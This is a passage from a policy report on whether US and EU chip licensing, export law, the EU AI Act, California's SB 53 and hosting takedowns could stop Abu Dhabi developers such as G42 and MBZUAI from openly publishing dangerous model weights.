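G42 had prepared for the deal in late 2023 by announcing that it would cut ties with Chinese technology firms and give up its investments in China. It was responding to American fears that China could get advanced US technology through the company, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. TNW reports that G42 also removed its Huawei equipment.

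Critics doubt that G42 fully cut its Chinese ties. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Committee Democrats, cites press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge, the ties were gone.

The investment came with an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, Microsoft describes it as an agreement between itself and G42, which the companies developed in close consultation with both governments. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says the agreement is binding and covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. TNW reports that Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 uses the technology. Microsoft's announcement doesn't reproduce the text or explain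 what happens if G42 breaks the agreement.

Of the four subjects, responsible AI is the most likely to include a rule on publishing dangerous models, but the public descriptions don't include one. In the same announcement, Microsoft promoted Jais, which was already free to download, as an addition to Azure's catalogue. Inception has since released larger Jais models. If the agreement has a rule on open weights, it evidently allows models as capable as these.

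Smith could use his seat on G42's board to object to a dangerous release, but Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the board, and Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention a veto. Microsoft probably has more influence from running much of G42's infrastructure than from the board seat. It has no comparable position at MBZUAI.

### The agreement between the two governments

On 15 May 2025, while President Trump was in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments unveiled the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership and plans for a data-centre campus with a capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42 will build the campus and operate it with American companies, according to the US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, estimated that the site could support up to 2.5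 million of Nvidia's B200 chips (The National, 2025).

The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, which is when chips, or access to them, reach someone Washington hasn't approved. The two governments reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and agreed to strengthen identity checks on those providers' customers. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) adds that the two governments would set up a working group within 30 days and make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

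Neither government mentions publishing models in these summaries. The UAE Embassy comes closest, calling the partnership a benchmark for "securing AI models, semiconductors and data". Securing a model usually means protecting its weights from theft. That matters to American companies that run closed models in Abu Dhabi, but it doesn't oblige an Emirati developer to keep its own weights secret.

The summaries also omit the number of chips the UAE would get. Two days before the announcement, Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that the governments were discussing 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. Under that plan, American companies would own most of the advanced chips in the UAE and could refuse to rent them to an Emirati developer.

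### Chip approvals up to December 2026

American companies got their chips before G42 did. Microsoft obtained licences under the Biden administration and more in September 2025, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft unveils $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. In October, Washington approved exports for Oracle and other American companies while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 on 19 November, according to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025).

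| Date | Recipient | Amount | Published conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| September 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s | As above |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
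| July 2026 | G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No stated limit | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| July 2026 | UAE government agencies | No stated limit | No licence needed, and no expiry date |
| July 2026 | Eight American companies, including Microsoft and Amazon | No stated limit | No licence needed, and no expiry date |

A GB300 does the work of many of the older A100s, so the first two rows can't be compared directly with the third. The first chips under the partnership had reached the UAE by May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy.

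The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* does not spell out the security and reporting requirements G42 must meet, which could include a private term on model releases. But Inception and its partners published Jais 2 less than three weeks after the export approval, and MBZUAI published K2 Horizon the following September. Any private term either didn't apply to those models or set a threshold above them.

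The July 2026 rule is public, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gives the reasons for it, including the UAE's support for American military operations and its commitment to preventing diversion. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to match its spending on AI data centres with investments in the United States.

G42's permission expires on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau decides otherwise. To keep it, G42 must become an American company by then or apply for a new approval, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

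The existing restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply. The law firm Covington's guide, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), explains that one of them requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or certain other countries, and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

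On a plain reading, this restriction does not cover open release. G42 would need an American licence to use these chips to train a weapons model for a Chinese military laboratory, but if MBZUAI trained an equally capable model for its own purposes and published it, the same laboratory could download it for free.

The rule also leaves the position of the other two developers unclear. The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees. TII might count as an agency because it sits under a government council. MBZUAI, a university that depends on the state, has a weaker claim, and the bureau doesn't list it among the approved recipients. It may need its own approval to import advanced chips, which would give Washington direct leverage over the developer of K2. It might also be able to rent computing time from G42 or an American cloud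 company.

### How G42 guards the chips

G42 operates its advanced American chips under data-centre security rules it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. Under these rules, G42 screens staff, restricts physical and remote access, logs activity and separates regulated systems from others. G42 says it developed these controls under the guidance of both governments and aligned them with American cybersecurity standards. According to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said the environment had approval under Commerce Department guidelines.

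In February 2026, G42 announced plans for a second layer, the Common Operating Picture. This would continuously verify where the chips are, who controls them and whether they are being used for an authorised purpose. G42 also intends to use cryptography to track work on the chips down to individual tokens.

Accounts differ on how much of this system exists. The State Department said after a meeting on 26 March that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The UAE Embassy later described it as a pilot, but wrote that G42 tracks every token and workload. Helberg called the arrangement voluntary, so G42 could presumably withdraw, though that would put its chip supply at risk.

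The system is meant to catch a Chinese company that secretly rents G42's chips. It might also reveal a large training run, since thousands of chips working together for weeks would be easy to detect, but it would not show what the finished model could do. If an authorised IFM researcher trained a model on these chips and then posted the weights online, G42 would not have acted against any of the system's published aims.

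The same controls could still be useful for safety. A data centre that screens its staff and logs every file transfer is a good place to keep dangerous model weights, and G42's framework calls for that kind of protection once a model crosses a threshold. Washington hasn't publicly required G42 to use the controls for this purpose.

### Refusing future chips

Cutting off chip sales after a dangerous release could punish Abu Dhabi and limit its next models, but it could not recall the weights. To prevent a release, American officials would have to threaten the cutoff beforehand, and Abu Dhabi would have to believe them.

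The threat of losing American chips would be serious in the long run, because G42 needs huge numbers of chips for the new campus and has no obvious supplier outside the United States. Semafor reported in 2025 that G42 was looking beyond Nvidia to AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, but all three are also American. G42 removed its Huawei equipment to please Washington, and going back would be expensive.

But a refusal would take effect slowly, because G42 would keep the chips it already had. Suppose it receives all 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025. Even if each were no faster than the older H200s that IFM used for K2 Horizon, together they could repeat the flagship's training run in about two days and complete one a hundred times larger in under seven months. G42 has other customers for these chips, so it probably wouldn't devote them all to one model, but a shortage of new chips would not stop it from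 training a dangerous one.

The threat will be most credible in early 2027, as G42's permission runs out. K2 could approach a dangerous level of hacking ability at about the same time. American officials would then have an unusually good opportunity to ask for a promise about model releases.

### Putting a release condition in the licence

Washington could impose a simple condition on the chips, requiring anyone who uses them to test large models for biological and cyber capabilities and report the results a month before publishing the weights. It could also ban publication above a set threshold. These terms would be much more useful than a later penalty because they would apply before a release.

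The July rule made this harder. When G42 needed licences, the Commerce Department could attach new conditions to each one. G42 can now import chips without a licence until April 2027, and UAE government agencies can do so indefinitely. To add a condition now, the department would have to change the rule or wait for G42 to apply again. The Secretary decides the scope of any new approval, so it could include a release condition.

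The department can change an export rule quickly by skipping the usual public comment period. The July rule took effect the day the bureau announced it. Writing a good condition would take longer, because officials would have to define a dangerous model and decide who does the testing. They would also have to make sure the condition covered MBZUAI, since a promise from G42 would not necessarily bind the university.

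### Pressure through suppliers

American companies could act faster than the government, because a cloud provider can suspend a customer's account within hours. But Amazon held only backups of K2 Horizon, so losing the account would not have stopped that release. Suspension would work better during training if the developer were renting the chips, as TII did from Amazon for Falcon 180B.

Cerebras had even more leverage over the first Jais, because the partners trained it on Cerebras machines in California. But Cerebras is unlikely to block a G42 model, because it could lose one of its most important customers. G42 owns part of Cerebras, and in 2026 it signed an agreement to install a Cerebras-powered supercomputer in India, according to *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026).

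The US government had some control over that relationship and gave it up. A committee led by the Treasury Department reviewed G42's investment in Cerebras on national security grounds and approved it in March 2025, according to Senate Banking Democrats. During the review, American officials could have asked G42 for a commitment on model releases.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people run them on its chips. Microsoft is more likely than Nvidia to help, since it has audit rights and a director on G42's board. But it would probably want a clear request from the government before confronting a partner in which it has invested $1.5 billion.

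An American majority shareholder could do more, because it could order Inception not to upload a model. G42 executives have discussed selling a majority stake. TNW points out that American ownership would also free G42 from renewing its chip permission. Washington could then no longer use the renewal date to bargain, though it would have an American owner to deal with. That owner would not control K2 as long as MBZUAI published it.

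### A call to Sheikh Tahnoon

Diplomatic pressure is the fastest option. If American officials learned that MBZUAI was about to publish a dangerous model, they could call Sheikh Tahnoon the same day. He could pass on the objection to any of the three developers, and he has direct access to Washington. According to TNW, The Wall Street Journal reported that he approached the White House himself after the war with Iran began.

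US officials could make a call without a new law or licence condition, and they would hardly need to mention chips. But they would need to know about the model, and if MBZUAI again published its safety tests after releasing the weights, they might learn of the danger too late.

The two governments already have a working group that could handle advance warnings. Its March 2026 meeting covered export controls and investment screening, and the State Department tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". A promise to share the results of dangerous-capability tests before publication would fit easily into these talks, and would probably do more to prevent a bad release than another rule about where the chips are.

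### Whether Washington would use its leverage

American officials may be reluctant to threaten the UAE because it has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Microsoft has also announced $15.2 billion of investment in the UAE. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has raised $49 billion through a fund for AI, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. The UAE is also a military partner, which Washington cited when it relaxed the chip rules.

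Senate Banking Democrats report that four days before Trump took office in 2025, entities associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. They list ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approvals, and suggest a possible "pay to play" scheme. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, saying that the United States wants to export AI chips. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

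Whether or not the allegation is true, Abu Dhabi's leaders might reasonably doubt a threat from Washington to cut off the UAE completely. They know that doing so would endanger American data centres, investments and military cooperation over a model that a university had released for free.

Washington could, however, threaten to withhold chips from G42 alone. In October 2025 it approved chips for American companies in the UAE while keeping G42 waiting, so it can already pressure G42 without stopping everyone else's business. Even the generous July rule gave G42 less than nine months. This administration clearly will use chips as leverage when it cares enough about the result.

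The American government has so far cared mainly about China and investment. A dangerous open model would raise its concern about China, because Chinese users could download the model as easily as anyone else. But American policy also favours open models, so officials would probably intervene only if K2 were about to give China or Iran a capability that neither could already download.

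## The law on releasing model weights

No law in the United States or the European Union clearly forbids an Abu Dhabi developer from publishing a dangerous model. EU law comes closest, because the EU's regulator can tell a developer to withdraw a model. American export law briefly covered some model weights, but it never covered weights that had been published. It now reaches a foreign release mainly by regulating the American individuals and companies that help with it.

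### An export rule that exempted publishing

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. K2-V2 used about 6% of that, the most training compute of any Abu Dhabi model with published figures.

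The rule was meant to reach foreign developers too. American export law normally covers goods and technology that are in the United States or come from there, but its "foreign direct product" rules extend it to some things made abroad with American technology. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) applies this to model weights. If a developer anywhere in the world trained a large enough closed model in a facility built around controlled American chips, the weights would fall under American law, and sending them to another country would need a licence. The bureau would presume against granting one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, which included France, Japan and Taiwan but not the UAE.

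If MBZUAI had trained a model above the threshold, it would have needed American permission to give the weights privately to the government of Uzbekistan, and would probably not have got it. But it could have published the same weights on Hugging Face, where anyone, including that government, could download them, because the rule did not control published models. The security guidelines for approved data centres also state that nothing in them prevents "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

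The rule also exempted any closed model that took less computing power to train than a developer would need to match the best published model. If open models kept improving, the bureau would have had to exempt more closed ones. The rule was meant to keep closed weights from China, not to stop developers from publishing their own. The exemption makes sense for that purpose, since there is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download one that is as capable.

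Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave companies 120 days after publication to comply, or until 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, including its control on model weights, arguing that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### What counts as published

The Diffusion Rule borrowed its exemption from a much older principle that is still in force. The federal regulation *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR) excludes unclassified technology or software from export control once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website meets this condition.

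K2 Horizon fits this description well, since anyone may copy it under Apache 2.0. Falcon 180B is a harder case because TII limits who may host it and requires redistributors to pass on its acceptable use policy. An American lawyer could call these terms restrictions on further dissemination. If that argument succeeded, a developer that tried to limit misuse through its licence would have less protection from export law than one that didn't.

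Some published encryption software remains controlled despite the exclusion, as do computer files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, even if they are already online. The Commerce Department could write a similar exception for the weights of models above a threshold of biological or cyber capability, though that threshold would be much harder to define than a gun.

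Such an exception would also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so MBZUAI could probably not bring the challenge from Abu Dhabi, but an American website that wanted to host the model could.

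### Whether American law reaches a model made in Abu Dhabi

Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, training K2 on Nvidia chips does not by itself put K2 under American export law. The main foreign product rule for advanced computing covers chips, computers and related equipment. The bureau added a separate paragraph for weights in 2025, which suggests it didn't think the existing rules covered them.

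American export law generally applies to unpublished technology that is physically in the United States, whoever owns it. IFM backed up K2 Horizon's checkpoints to Amazon's cloud and has a laboratory in Silicon Valley, and the first Jais was trained in California. If copies of a new model were in the United States before its release, the American government could require a licence to send them abroad. MBZUAI could avoid this by keeping another copy in Abu Dhabi and uploading it from there.

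Other American rules apply to people and companies instead of goods. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* bars any "U.S. person" from supporting the development of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a licence. The term covers American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States, including everyone working at IFM's Silicon Valley laboratory. "Support" includes any job or service that the person knows may assist such a weapons programme. The rule applies even when the item involved is not under American control.

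If IFM's tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and an engineer in California prepared the upload anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the engineer knew the release might assist weapons makers. The engineer could reply that the rule covers helping a weapons programme, not publishing a general-purpose model for millions of people. The engineer would probably win if there was no identifiable weapons maker. But deliberately breaking export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, so a cautious employee might refuse to take part.

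Publication may not be a complete defence either. The regulation expressly excludes published information from its restrictions on helping Chinese chip factories, but has no such exclusion for the weapons restrictions. It also lets the bureau write to particular people telling them that an activity "could involve" prohibited support and so needs a licence. A letter like this to IFM's American staff before a release would settle whether they could take part. It would not bind a colleague in Abu Dhabi who was not a U.S. person.

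The same regulation restricts support for military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries, but it does not name the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed extending the restrictions to a wider range of foreign military and intelligence users, but the narrower version was still in force in August 2026. Even the wider version would have restricted whom Americans may help, so it would apply much more readily to a secret contract with an army than to a public download.

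### The order that made Anthropic withdraw two models

The Commerce Department stretched these powers on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

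The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence. It sends these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards.

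The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreigners from every country. The letter also treated using a model as receiving the technology. Someone who prompts Claude gets an answer but never sees the weights, and the bureau has said before that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as its release. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

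This weakness would not help a developer that hands over weights. Harvard Law Review calls access to the weights "probably a technology release", because the weights and the model's architecture together make up the whole model. The department would have a better argument for stopping an American company from publishing a dangerous model than it had against Anthropic, at least until the weights were public.

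A foreign developer's position differs for practical as well as legal reasons. Anthropic is an American company that ran its models on servers it controlled, so it could obey within hours and restore the models later. MBZUAI is a foreign university that may hold its weights outside the United States, and American officials could not fine or prosecute it in Abu Dhabi. If the letter arrived after the release, the model would remain on thousands of computers even if MBZUAI fully obeyed. MBZUAI could also argue that the weights were already published and therefore outside export law. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but "only at the right chokepoints". For K2, these chokepoints are the chips, the American staff and the American companies that store or host the model.

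The Anthropic order also influenced other American developers. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had stated that it did not create a mandatory licence for releasing models. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. The think tank often criticises the administration, but the sequence of events supports its argument.

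The Trump administration finished a framework for frontier models in August and kept the text secret. Two months later, it was still unclear which models the framework covered, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it excluded open models and relied on developers to cooperate. Excluding open models is odd if the government is concerned about safeguards, since anyone who downloads an open model can remove them.

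American officials had also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged copying of American ones. After industry campaigned against this, Tech Policy Press argued that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce the risks. If the US government restricted Chinese open models, it could use the same rule against K2, though it has shown no sign of wanting to.

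### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. MBZUAI might argue that K2 is academic research, but this would be hard to maintain because MBZUAI advertises the flagship model as "enterprise-ready" and has announced that companies including Amazon and Cerebras offer it through an API.

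Under the Act, developers of most open models don't have to write the technical documentation that other developers must keep for regulators and customers, provided they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. K2 Horizon should qualify for this exemption, but Falcon might not, because TII can add new forbidden uses to its licence at any time.

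The exemption does not apply to a model that poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. These duties do not ban publishing weights outright, but a developer that found its model could help a novice build a biological weapon would struggle to show that it had adequately reduced that risk if it released the weights to everyone.

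Estimates from published figures put all the K2 models below the threshold. The Act's preamble says that the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training text, which those estimates leave out. If IFM used a model with 70 billion active parameters to generate the 10 trillion synthetic tokens for K2 Horizon, that would add about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (two operations per parameter per token) and bring the flagship's total to about 3.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

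Its successor could easily exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 34 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission could learn about the model months before its release. This early notice may be the most useful part of the Act for preventing a dangerous release.

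The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's abilities, size and number of users. A small model with unusual hacking skill could qualify, though for an open model the Commission would probably discover this only after the release.

### What a recall could do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If necessary, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risks, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

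These powers could work well before a model is published. The Commission could tell MBZUAI not to put a model on the European market until it had dealt with the risks, and a model on Hugging Face is available in Europe by default. MBZUAI could try to exclude Europe in its licence, as the Chinese company Tencent does for some Hunyuan models, but it would then have to give up Apache 2.0, which allows use everywhere, and Europeans could still easily obtain a copy.

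After a model's weights are published, a recall would mostly be directed at the wrong party, because the developer no longer controls the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that current governance frameworks are not equipped to address this problem. The Act treats a recall as returning a product or disabling its use. A developer can do this for software that connects to its servers, but not for a file on a private computer.

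The procedure is also much slower than downloading a model. The Commission would first have to learn of the danger, evaluate the model and hear from the developer. On a one-gigabit connection, the full K2 Horizon flagship downloads in about 100 minutes and a 7-billion-parameter model in about two minutes.

### IFM's Paris office

The AI Act would apply to K2 even if IFM had no office in Paris, but the office makes the Act easier to enforce. European officials would have someone nearby to question, and if IFM has money or equipment in France, they might be able to collect a fine there. A fine against a state university in Abu Dhabi with no assets in Europe would be much harder to collect.

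IFM could close the office if the rules became too burdensome, but it would lose some of the European researchers it opened the office to attract. MBZUAI also wants European companies to use K2, and they would be reluctant to build products on a model that the Commission had ordered off the market. Losing them would probably worry MBZUAI more than the fine.

### California's SB 53

California is the American state most closely connected to K2. Hector Liu directs IFM's Silicon Valley Research Lab and spoke for it at the K2 Horizon launch. The state's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

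No K2 model is close to SB 53's training-compute threshold. The flagship would need about 40 times as much compute to reach it, so the law does not currently apply to IFM, regardless of how much of the work its California staff do. This could change if Abu Dhabi used its new chips to train one very large model, since a run with 100 times the flagship's compute would be well above the threshold.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | K2-V2 as a share of it | Effect on a published model above it |
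| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 63% | Loses the open-source exemption and must reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 6% | Developer must publish a transparency report |
| AI Diffusion Rule (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | 6% | None, because published weights were exempt |

Above the threshold, the developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it makes the model available. If a company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, SB 53 also requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. MBZUAI is unlikely to earn that much by itself. But affiliates include organisations under common control, so California could argue that the revenue of Abu Dhabi's state companies counts too.

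SB 53 could make a developer's voluntary promises enforceable, though it doesn't forbid dangerous releases. If MBZUAI adopted a framework like G42's and became large enough to fall under the law's stricter rules, it would break California law by publishing a model it had committed to withhold in that framework. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since making no specific promises would reduce their legal risk.

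The federal government may also weaken the law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that sought to pre-empt or penalise state AI rules that his administration considered burdensome, according to DWT (2025). The order can't repeal a state law on its own, and the law firm expected states to challenge any steps to carry it out.

### Removing a model from Hugging Face

The developer could remove a model most easily, because it controls its own Hugging Face account. Inception could delete Jais in minutes, and Sheikh Tahnoon could presumably persuade MBZUAI to delete K2. Hugging Face could also act on its own. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board, but copies kept circulating elsewhere.

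It is less clear who could force Hugging Face to remove a model. The company is American, so the Commerce Department could send it the kind of letter it sent Anthropic, perhaps under the rules on supporting weapons programmes. Hugging Face could respond that the weights were already published, and could invoke the First Amendment. The Treasury's sanctions powers explicitly exempt "informational materials", which might protect the weights too. A letter might still work for a few weeks, because a company facing possible criminal penalties may obey first and sue later. Anthropic, for example, complied with an order of doubtful legality.

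European authorities can order websites to remove illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The weights of a dangerous model are not obviously illegal content, though the argument that they are would be stronger once the European Commission had restricted the model under the AI Act. Hugging Face would find such an order hard to ignore because it has offices in Paris and many European users.

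How much a removal achieved would depend on how quickly it happened. A new K2 flagship could have thousands of downloads within hours, and users would soon post compressed versions under their own names. Hugging Face could search for known files and block them, but altered versions are harder to recognise. People could also share the weights through file-sharing networks or Chinese model sites, where American and European officials could not easily order a removal.

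Taking down the main copy would still deter casual users and break programs that download the model automatically. For a very large model, officials could do more by going to the companies that host it. Few people own the hardware to run K2 Horizon's flagship, so most users depend on hosts such as Amazon, Cerebras and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company. Washington or Brussels could put pressure on all three. If they stopped offering the model, its remaining users would mainly be those with their own expensive hardware, who could include a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group. With a 7-billion-parameter model, pressure on cloud companies would do very little, because users can run it at home.
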